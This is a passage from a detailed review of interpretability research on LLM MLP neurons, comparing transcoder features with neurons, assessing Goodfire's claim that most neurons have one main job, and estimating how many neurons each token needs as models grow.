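Transcoder features that match no single neuron could still describe real combinations of neurons. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether each transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the MLP does. Two functions can have the same output for an input and still respond differently when that input changes slightly. For example, $x^2$ and $x + 2$ both equal 4 when $x = 2$, but a small increase in $x$ raises $x^2$ about four times as much as $x + 2$.

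A layer's Jacobian on one token is the matrix of how each output responds to a small change in each input. In Gemma 3 4B, the average cosine similarity between the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's was only about 0.3. It was the same with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the other features. Neuron features score higher partly because of how they are defined, since a feature that reads and writes the same directions as a neuron will contribute a similar term to the Jacobian. The result for the other features is more informative. They improve the reconstruction of the layer's output but hardly help to describe how the layer responds to changes in its input.

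Preliminary results for two cross-layer transcoders are similar. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This could mean that these features describe circuits the model does not have, but a feature that correctly combined several neurons from different layers would also not closely resemble any one of them.

The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted features that appeared in both. SAEs are known to disagree on many features in this test. These are the counts for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

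| Dictionary width | Features found with both seeds | Neuron features | Share of the stable features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times wider only roughly doubled the number of stable features. The widest dictionary had about 22,000, close to the layer's 20,480 poles. The pattern was stronger in SAEs trained on the layer's output, where 83.4% of neuron features reappeared with a second seed, compared with 1.2% of other features.

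However, all the transcoders in the table use TopK. With JumpReLU, which Google's public transcoders for Gemma 3 use, about 67,000 of a dictionary's 262,000 features appeared with both seeds, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of these stable features match no neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what they are. Their broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP is therefore much better supported for TopK transcoders than for JumpReLU ones.

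TopK training also leaves many features close to where they started. The input direction of the median non-neuron feature still had a cosine similarity of 0.48 with its random starting direction, which would help explain why different seeds give different features. When the researchers started the features at neuron directions instead, 92% kept an input cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and the unexplained variance was only slightly higher. The number of neuron-like features in a dictionary therefore depends partly on how people train it.

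### Addition in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B

The clearest comparison between neurons and the transcoder features that copy them comes from a study of arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers took the part of the activations that represents the sum and inserted it into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14.

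To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues trained a method to locate the few directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. They then selected the neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely in the space spanned by those directions. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed the threshold for addition. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero instead reduced it to 86%.

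The 28 neurons fall into groups that track the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the period-10 group writes a direction that represents a last digit of 2, and the period-2 group indicates an even number. Silencing the two period-2 neurons shifted probability towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

These neurons also show why it can help to keep the gate and up terms separate. In questions about hours, neuron 8887 has a large gate activation when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and a large up activation when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron multiplies the two activations, and the combined input direction alone would not show how it uses each number. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between gate and up in this way in questions about months, weekdays and hours, though not in plain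 addition.

Other methods find many of the same units. Arora and colleagues identified single neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model for the last digit of a sum and for whether the sum is odd or even. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues ranked neurons by a simple gradient score. The top 40 included 60.7% to 93.3% of the arithmetic neurons, depending on the task.

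Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for the addition circuit in three transcoders for layer 18. In one with 131,072 features, 87 wrote to the space that carries the sum, and 63 of these closely matched the output vectors of the 28 neurons. Removing the 63 reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing all 87 reduced it to 30.6%, almost as much as silencing the neurons. The researchers call the other 24 features artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But the 24 must carry some of the same information as the 63, since removing both groups reduced accuracy much more than removing the 63 alone.

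Few behaviours are likely to be this simple. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of up to 128 neurons that recur across ten million prompts. They found thousands, including a group of six neurons that makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They counted a group as explaining the contribution of a set of layers if removing the group substantially changed the model's prediction, but removing almost all the other neurons in those layers did not. On new prompts, a group explained the contribution of at least one layer 10.3% of the time, and of at least twelve layers 3.3% of the time. The search could have missed other groups, so the true figures could be higher.

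### More neuron features in larger Gemma models

Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 cover four model sizes. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted neuron features two thirds of the way through each model, using a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Poles in one MLP layer | Poles as a share of dictionary width | Neuron features in the dictionary | Neuron features among activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13,824 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 57.9% |
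| Gemma 3 4B | 20,480 | 7.8% | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30,720 | 11.7% | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43,008 | 16.4% | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features can make up a larger share of the dictionary in larger models even if neurons don't become better units. All four dictionaries have 262,144 features, while the number of neurons in a layer roughly triples from the smallest model to the largest. If a transcoder made one copy of every pole, neuron features would rise from 5.3% to 16.4% of the dictionary without any change in how clear the neurons are.

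The 27B figure is much higher than this, at more than two neuron features per pole. The excess seems to depend on the layer and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, neuron features rise from 3.6% to 17.7% of the dictionary, close to what the number of poles would predict. Under these settings, their share of active features shows no steady trend, at 48%, 53%, 43% and 55% from the smallest model to the largest. The evidence that neuron features remain common in larger models is stronger than the evidence that they become more dominant.

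Their share of late-layer nodes in attribution graphs does rise steadily, from 46% in the 1B model to 70% in the 27B model when the graphs keep 100 features per token. However, the graphs explain less of the larger models, with the median replacement score falling from 0.62 to 0.49. This score measures how much of an answer the graph traces back to the prompt instead of to errors. Dictionary width could affect both trends, so a fair test would need dictionaries that grow with the model.

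A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that neurons matter in the 27B model. The chat version of Gemma 3 27B often writes as if it were distressed when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced this behaviour to a pool of neurons and had Claude select 41 that seemed related to apology or distress. They reversed these neurons' output vectors and made them four times as long. The share of conversations that Claude rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness did not change. The transcoder comparisons, by contrast, all used base models, which have not been trained as chatbots.

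Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison further because they have so many neurons. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons and therefore 263,168 poles, slightly more than the number of features in a typical transcoder. A transcoder of that size could at best give each pole one copy, which would make it pointless. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one on a single layer and found that only 15.8% of its features were neuron features, which covered about a quarter of the neurons. They advise against using transcoders on these models. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also be more specific. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the test with two-word phrases succeeded 20.1% of the time in finding a neuron whose strongest example contained the phrase, compared with less than 1% in the two smaller models without experts.

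## Goodfire's claim that most neurons in large models have one main job

The most active transcoder features are often near-copies of neurons, so researchers might do better to describe the neurons themselves. Nick Cammarata made the boldest case for this in October 2026. Three years earlier, he had started OpenAI's project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata is now at Goodfire and believes researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a companion paper on an open mixture-of-experts model.

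### The 90% estimate

Cammarata's figures are for poles rather than whole neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor offshoots into similar things. About 7% do two related jobs, and his team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

He calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. He explains that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations are included, how deep the layer is and what counts as "one thing". In a few sets that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by strong activations, but the samples were small. He doubts that a single score matters much but included one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

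The number of jobs a neuron appears to have depends heavily on the cutoff for weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In Cammarata's experience, including weaker activations mostly adds related things like these. A strict rater could still count three jobs for the Titanic neuron, while a lenient rater would count only one.

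The cutoff can also be set in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 20, and it goes above 10 on one token in 10,000. A cutoff at half the maximum keeps only that token, while a cutoff at the 97th percentile keeps 300 tokens, 299 of which are weaker firings that may include many offshoots. Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron by its own range rather than apply one percentile to all. That may suit the neurons better, but it gives the analyst more freedom in choosing the cutoff.

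Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the share with one job. Transluce's "east coast" neuron, for example, has one job per pole but two as a whole, because its negative pole responds to the Pacific Northwest. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that 90% of neurons do one thing.

For the same reasons, the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much clearer neurons have become. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, points out that the two studies used different models, tools and standards.

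### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata cares more about why features share a neuron than about how many do. If the reason is superposition, a researcher who knows one of the neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others.

Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity has a different cause, which he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one meaning and gains related meanings during training, which can lead to further ones. His example is a neuron that detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would conclude that the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

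高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, illustrates the idea with an image neuron that might at first recognise only rapeseed flowers. It could then start responding to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, even though rapeseed and broccoli seem an odd pair.

A person can connect almost any two concepts through enough reasonable steps, so a path that someone works out afterwards is weak evidence that the neuron developed along it. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training provide a better test. If Cammarata is right, the response to "diy" should appear after the response to "iy" and before the response to "do it yourself". He and colleagues first described the idea in 2021, before he had watched neurons grow during training, and he reports that it has held up everywhere he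 has looked since.

Some neurons still look like mixtures. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into subunits, describes three in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages on chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method divided them into 24, 19 and 24 subunits. Cammarata would expect neurons in a small model to be broad, because a network with few neurons uses one for a whole category and gives the members separate neurons only when it has more. But web styling and conversation do not form an obvious category. Tracing these neurons through training would show whether each one's different responses grew from a common origin.

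A neuron can be awkward to use even if there is a sensible explanation for how it came to have several meanings. When the "iy" neuron fires, for example, an analyst still has to find out which of its meanings is relevant.

### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

Tigges and colleagues try to settle what counts as one job by looking at what the neuron does in the network instead of how similar its texts seem. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them on each token. The procedure has three main steps:

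1. Take a text on which the neuron fires, and trace which upstream neurons drove the activation and which downstream neurons used the result. These neurons and their connections form a subcircuit.
2. Repeat this for many texts, and group similar subcircuits. Each group is called a mode.
3. Identify what the neuron contributes in each mode, and how much the mode matters to the model.

A neuron might fire on recipes, shampoo labels and chemistry instructions. It has one mode if the same upstream neurons detect a list of ingredients each time and the same downstream neurons use its signal to predict a comma, even though counting by topic would give it three jobs. If it also fires on surnames, with different upstream and downstream neurons, it has a second mode.

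Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. Neurons with several important modes had few enough for the method to separate. One neuron represents Colorado but has a rare mode for "Tornado". This could be an offshoot like the one from "iy" to "diy", since both words end in "ado", but that is only a guess. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

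The procedure could find few modes even if neurons were no more specialized than random directions. A neuron's output vector never changes, so its direct connections to later neurons have fixed weights, and the downstream half of its subcircuits will tend to look alike. The same is true of any fixed mixture of neurons, so a comparison with random directions is important. If random directions also had one dominant mode, the result would reflect the grouping method more than the neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, but the main figures in their abstract are not measured against them.

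The paper doesn't confirm the 90% estimate either, though its result points in the same direction. It reports that a majority of neurons have one dominant mode, which is a much weaker finding than one main job in 90% of poles. The neurons are also from a different model than the one Cammarata audited, and a mode is not the same as a job in his sense.

### Descriptions that agents write and test

In 2023, GPT-4 wrote its neuron descriptions from a few passages without running any experiments. According to DeepTech深科技, Goodfire's AI agents look at a neuron's activations, propose an explanation, check the neuron's upstream and downstream connections, and search for counterexamples. Goodfire also had agents examine up to 100,000 attribution graphs.

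Tigges and colleagues tested the resulting descriptions in three main ways. In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy contrast because a judge can tell a passage about the Titanic from a random web page even with a description as broad as "ships", which a random page is unlikely to mention. High accuracy can also hide many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages where the neuron fires and on passages where it doesn't. The judge will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions will be correct.

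A harder test in the essay used 200 randomly chosen neurons. Agents wrote new texts that should activate each neuron according to its description, and near misses that were similar in meaning but should not. The neurons fired strongly on 76% of the texts meant to activate them and on 11% of the near misses. The 76% covers only the descriptions that the team could assess. Even so, the result is impressive compared with the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL, in which only 64% of fitting phrases activated their neurons at all, even though the auditors had picked the neurons with the best descriptions. This test is also better evidence than the 95% figure because it includes near misses, and a description that is too broad would produce more false alarms.

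In the simulation test, a judge model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues then measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predicted values could repair. Where the neuron fires strongly, the predicted values repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that can be repaired, they would repair 0.058, or 58% of the total damage. This test is more demanding than detection because the predicted values have to be useful to the rest of the model.

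For the last test, a model used a neuron's description to write text meant to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. It produced passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Copying from the corpus could not have produced this result, so the description must capture something that activates the neuron. But a description can pass this test while missing half of what a neuron does. The Llama neuron that promotes "John" responds to both password cracking and the Gospels, and a model given a description that mentions only the Gospels might still write text that activates it more strongly than anything in the corpus.

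### The strongest few per cent

Most of the evidence concerns strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its downstream influence when its activation is among its highest 3% or lowest 3%. The stronger an activation was, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely the researchers could describe it.

It makes sense to start with the strong activations, because silencing the weak ones in the model's experts raised the loss by only 2.9%, so the weak ones matter little on average. They may still matter for particular outputs, as Transluce noticed, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were less clear than transcoder features once weaker firings were included. Goodfire's results are therefore good evidence that agents can describe the important firings of most neurons, but much weaker evidence about what else those neurons do.

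Judges also disagree about how finely to divide a neuron's meanings. Liu and colleagues started from the opposite assumption, that many neurons respond to unrelated patterns, and their method gave one neuron separate descriptions for two kinds of town. Cammarata would probably count these as one job. He acknowledges that his percentages depend on such choices, including whether to combine similar idioms from two languages.

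Judging neurons by their output partly avoids this problem. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, which supports Cammarata's view that a neuron's contribution is usually clear in context.

### Eighteen neurons and *The Lion King*

Goodfire also uses groups of neurons to explain particular answers. In one demonstration, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain. Goodfire found a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons in an attribution graph and removed them. The model then answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

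The 18 neurons clearly matter as a group, but the new answer is still a character from *The Lion King*. Information about the film must have remained after their removal, which makes it less clear what they contributed.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) points out that Goodfire's public account does not explain how the team settled on 18 neurons or how it removed them. Yavuz did not test those neurons, but ran similar experiments on smaller models.

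The first experiment shows why random neurons can be a misleading comparison. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons for each question and set them to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly changed between questions. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

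The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, including one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz took 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step. Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this led the model to rank the intermediate answer above the right one in 28 of 32 cases. Changing random neurons never had this effect. Values taken from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. Small models often give the intermediate answer by mistake anyway, so a model may output "Simba" only because something has disturbed the second step.

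Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma 3 1B and eight in Llama 3.2 1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model was less confident, though Yavuz noticed the pattern only after seeing some of the results. The 18 neurons named in a circuit diagram may therefore be one of several sets that would produce the same change.

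In a later and more complete test at Goodfire, Shilov and colleagues examined the six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the model's predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept these six, along with four neurons that are important for many kinds of text, and removed every other neuron in the same six layers, the divergence was only 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so the group seems to work through the neurons' combined effect. This makes it hard to learn what a neuron does by switching off only that neuron, even when its description is accurate.

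### The evidence for trillion-parameter models

Cammarata's claim about the largest models has much less published support. The essay reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, naming Kimi K3, and says the companion paper gives more detail. That paper's abstract and introduction describe findings for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but do not mention Kimi K3. DeepTech深科技 had already cautioned in October that the figures for both Qwen and Kimi needed a fuller technical paper.

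Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company records activations from a trillion-parameter model. So Goodfire can probably collect the data it would need, but recording activations doesn't show that the neurons have clear meanings. To support the claim, the company would have to publish how many of Kimi K3's neurons it sampled, how it chose them, and how well their descriptions predicted new firings. The claim may be right, but for now outsiders have no comparable results to check it with.

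### Which texts make neurons look clear

Even a complete set of results for Kimi K3 would depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post from 14 November, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate behaviour nobody has seen, but explanations that work on familiar text may fail on unusual text. The post proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

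It also suggests five harder kinds of text:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens and other sequences that cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise during later training
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

No one, including Goodfire, has replied to the post. The problem it raises is older than Goodfire's work, and Shone and Dunlap say that one reason researchers gave up on neurons was that explanations change with the dataset. Jailbreaks deserve particular attention because ADAG produced a misleading "safeguard" label in its test on harmful medical advice.

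In a mixture-of-experts model, the router also affects which text a neuron is tested on, because it sends each expert only some of the tokens. A neuron may look selective just because its expert receives similar tokens. inneratom-ai checked this in two such models by sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may matter less in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, but inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

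inneratom-ai has also announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate. Its value will depend on whether the raters agree on what counts as one job before they see the neurons, and on whether they look beyond the strongest activations.

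## How many neurons each token needs as models grow

Even with good descriptions of single neurons, we still need to know how many neurons someone would have to read to follow one prediction. Researchers estimate this with an ablation test: on each token, they keep the most active neurons in every MLP layer, set the rest to zero, and measure how much the loss rises. Suppose a layer has six neurons with activations of 9, −7, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the test keeps two. The layer's output is then $9w_1 - 7w_2$, where $w_i$ is the output weight vector of neuron $i$. The two strongest neurons may be different on the next token.

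### 320 neurons out of 4,096

In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320, or 7.8%, the loss rose by 2.9%.

Each layer also has a shared expert, which runs on every token, and the test left all its neurons on. According to inneratom-ai, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. This fits a shared expert with 512 neurons:

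$$\frac{320 + 512}{4096 + 512} = \frac{832}{4608} \approx 18\%$$

Many of those 512 neurons are presumably weak on any given token. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and chosen experts' neurons together, keeping 12% of them was enough to stay within the same rise in loss. That is about 550 neurons per layer, over 70% more than the 320 in the original result.

The loss is an average over all tokens, so a small rise can hide serious damage to a particular ability. Tigges and colleagues restored the model's reasoning by putting back "double-negative" activations. The name seems to refer to neurons whose gate and up terms are both negative, which usually gives them small positive activations. A test that ranks neurons by strength will therefore discard most double-negative activations, even if many of them together help the model. Gerstner and Schütze had already found a neuron whose link to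 the word "again" appeared only when both terms were negative. Following the model's reasoning therefore takes more neurons than the 2.9% result suggests.

### The same budget in 23 models

The sparsity figures from Goodfire's paper come from one model. On 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai published results for 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, of which 17 were dense (not divided into experts) and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. These are the results for the four dense families, with the increase in model size added for comparison:

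| Family | Smallest and largest model | Increase in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase in neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

As models grow, the share of neurons they need falls in all four families, but the number rises. In Gemma 3, the smallest model needs 37.9% of its neurons (14,000 of roughly 37,000), while the largest needs 21.5% (286,000 of about 1.33 million). The largest model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs about 20 times as many.

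The families differ partly because they cover different ranges of size, but the trends vary a lot even after allowing for this. Each doubling in parameters adds about 58% to the number of neurons kept in Gemma 3, 49% in Qwen3, 35% in OLMo and 18% in Granite. Granite's 2-billion-parameter model also needs more neurons than OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model. Design and training evidently matter as well as size, so these figures are a poor basis for predicting how many neurons a trillion-parameter model would need.

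The study was inneratom-ai's first post on the forum LessWrong, and its authors are little known. They asked for criticism, particularly from Goodfire, but the post had no comments a day later. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons, and 21.5% of that total is about 286,600, which matches the reported figure. This match doesn't verify the 21.5% share, but an earlier study by a different group found a similar trend.

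### A test based on accuracy

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues tested how many activations a model can lose before its accuracy falls by more than 1% (*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, 2025). They averaged accuracy over nine standard tasks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and trivia. For each token, they kept the smallest set of neurons whose absolute activations added up to at least a chosen fraction of the layer's total. With activations of 6, 3 and 1 and a fraction of 0.9, for example, they would keep the first two. A token whose activity is spread over many neurons keeps more of them. Keeping a fixed number of neurons instead gave very similar results.

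Multiplying their percentages by the number of neurons in each base Gemma 3 model gives these counts:

| Model | Layers | Neurons in the model | Share kept | Neurons kept per token | Neurons kept per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 179,712 | 49.8% | 89,000 | 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 348,160 | 41.4% | 144,000 | 4,200 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 737,280 | 30.5% | 225,000 | 4,700 |
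| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 1,333,248 | 25.9% | 345,000 | 5,600 |

The number of neurons kept rises 3.9-fold from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Most of the increase comes from the larger model having 2.4 times as many layers. Each layer is about three times as wide but needs only 1.6 times as many neurons, so someone interpreting the larger model would mainly have more layers to follow.

The chat versions of the larger Gemma models need a smaller share of their neurons. The 27-billion-parameter version needs only 16%, but that is still about 213,000 neurons, compared with about 90,000 in the smallest chat model.

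The count doesn't always rise with model size within a family. In Qwen2.5, it falls from about 207,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model to about 188,000 in the 14-billion-parameter model, then rises to about 608,000 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute these fluctuations partly to uneven changes in depth and width. The count also depends on the task, and there was no clear rule for which tasks needed more neurons.

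*Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) also reports that larger transformers activate a smaller proportion of their neurons, so three studies support this finding. There is also good evidence that the number of neurons each token needs generally rises with model size, but how much it rises depends heavily on the model family and the test.

### Why the counts are uncertain

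A 2.9% rise in loss may do more harm in a large model than in a small one. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0, a large one has a loss of 2.0, and the text is unpredictable enough that no model could get below 1.7. A 2.9% rise adds 0.087 to the small model's loss, which is 7% of the gap between its loss and the lowest possible one. It adds only 0.058 to the large model's loss, but this is 19% of its gap. If harm were measured as a share of this gap and held equal across models, the large model would probably have to keep even more neurons.

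Converting each rise in loss into lost training compute, as Bushnaq did for sparse autoencoders, would address this problem. But this requires a scaling curve (a formula relating loss to compute), and Neel Nanda noted in the same discussion that the right curve is usually hard to find.

The counts may also be too high, because a neuron's activation is an imperfect measure of its importance. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 3 adds more to the residual stream than one with an activation of 4 and an output vector of length 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related mismatch when they looked at transcoder features that closely match neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The neuron matching the strongest feature had a median rank of 12 among the layer's neurons, and the one matching the 32nd-strongest had a median rank of about 250. A transcoder that keeps only a few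 dozen features can therefore include neurons that a strict cutoff would drop.

Setting the weak neurons to zero also removes their average contribution, which could be described once rather than read again on every token. Szatkowski and colleagues consider their results a lower limit on how sparse the activations are, since methods designed for particular layers might need fewer neurons. The counts are therefore better for comparing models under one rule than for finding the minimum number of neurons a prediction needs.

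### The router's share of the credit

Mixture-of-experts models might slow the rise, because developers can add experts without running more of them on each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs about 550 neurons per layer on inneratom-ai's test, while Gemma 3 27B needs about 4,600. But Qwen3.6 uses only about 3 billion parameters on each token, so a smaller dense model is a fairer comparison. Qwen2.5-3B needed about 3,200 neurons per layer in the accuracy test. The two tests are different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that dividing a layer into experts reduces the number of neurons a reader has to follow.

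inneratom-ai found that Granite 3B-A800M needed more neurons than the smaller Granite 1B-A400M, mostly because it has more layers. However, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) found that newer models in the same mixture-of-experts family performed better than older ones while using fewer neurons.

Neurons inside experts may also be easier to interpret. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether classifiers could recognise properties of the text from only a few neurons, and concluded that neurons in experts were less polysemantic than those in dense layers. The difference was greater in models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts on each token.

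But a neuron can seem specialised because of the tokens it receives. For example, if a neuron responds to any capitalised word, its strongest activations across ordinary text would include the names of people, cities and companies. If a router sent the neuron's expert only the days of the week, its strongest activations would all be on days, and an analyst might wrongly call it a "days of the week" neuron.

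In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai's k-means clustering made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves every centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps. The study measured selectivity by counting how many different tokens accounted for each neuron's strongest activations within a group.

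A description of the neuron can still be useful. The router is part of the model, so if the neuron only receives days of the week, "days of the week" correctly predicts when it will fire. The description is less reliable when unusual text leads the router to send the expert something else. The description is also weak evidence that training made the neuron itself more specialised. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Goodfire's model.

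### Reading a whole forward pass

At one minute per neuron, a person would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to examine the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for one token. The smallest model's 14,000 neurons would take about six weeks.

An automated system has an easier job because it has to describe each neuron only once. Transluce paid less than five cents per neuron to describe those in Llama 3.1 8B. At that price, describing all 1.33 million neurons in Gemma 3 27B would cost about $61,000. The system could then look up the descriptions of the active neurons. At ten words each, though, the descriptions for a single token would total nearly three million words, and they wouldn't explain how the neurons work together. The system would have to group neurons or select the ones relevant to a particular question, and any errors in that selection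 would affect the explanation.

Counting the neurons each token needs also doesn't test Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job. A model could need hundreds of thousands of neurons on every token even if each one were clear. Despite its title, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* mainly challenges the idea that sparse activity makes a large model easy to understand as a whole.

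### Why a circuit can be so much smaller

Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In the accuracy test, the same model had to keep 48% of its neurons on each token, or about 221,000. These results are compatible because one test preserves verb agreement and the other preserves accuracy.

The verb circuit has to preserve only the difference between two logits, such as those for "have" and "has". A neuron that raises both by 3 doesn't change this difference, so the circuit can leave it out. The same neuron could strongly affect whether the model writes a verb at all. The loss depends on the probability of whichever token comes next, so a circuit tested on ordinary text has to preserve all the information that helps predict that token, including the topic, the grammar and the style. It also has to preserve any information at the current position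 that the model uses to predict later tokens.

The circuit test also holds the other neurons at their average values instead of setting them to zero. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on every sentence in the test, replacing it with its average changes nothing, so the neuron doesn't count as part of the circuit. Setting it to zero would remove its contribution and could damage the prediction. The 200 neurons account for the differences between sentences, while the other neurons still provide much of what the sentences have in common.

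A small circuit can therefore answer a specific question well, such as why the model chose a plural verb. Safety researchers often have such questions and may never need to read the other neurons. But they have to know the question before they can look for the circuit. When they search for unexpected behaviour, they can't start from a known pair of answers, so they have to examine far more of the neurons active on each token.

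## Whether MLP neurons store features in superposition

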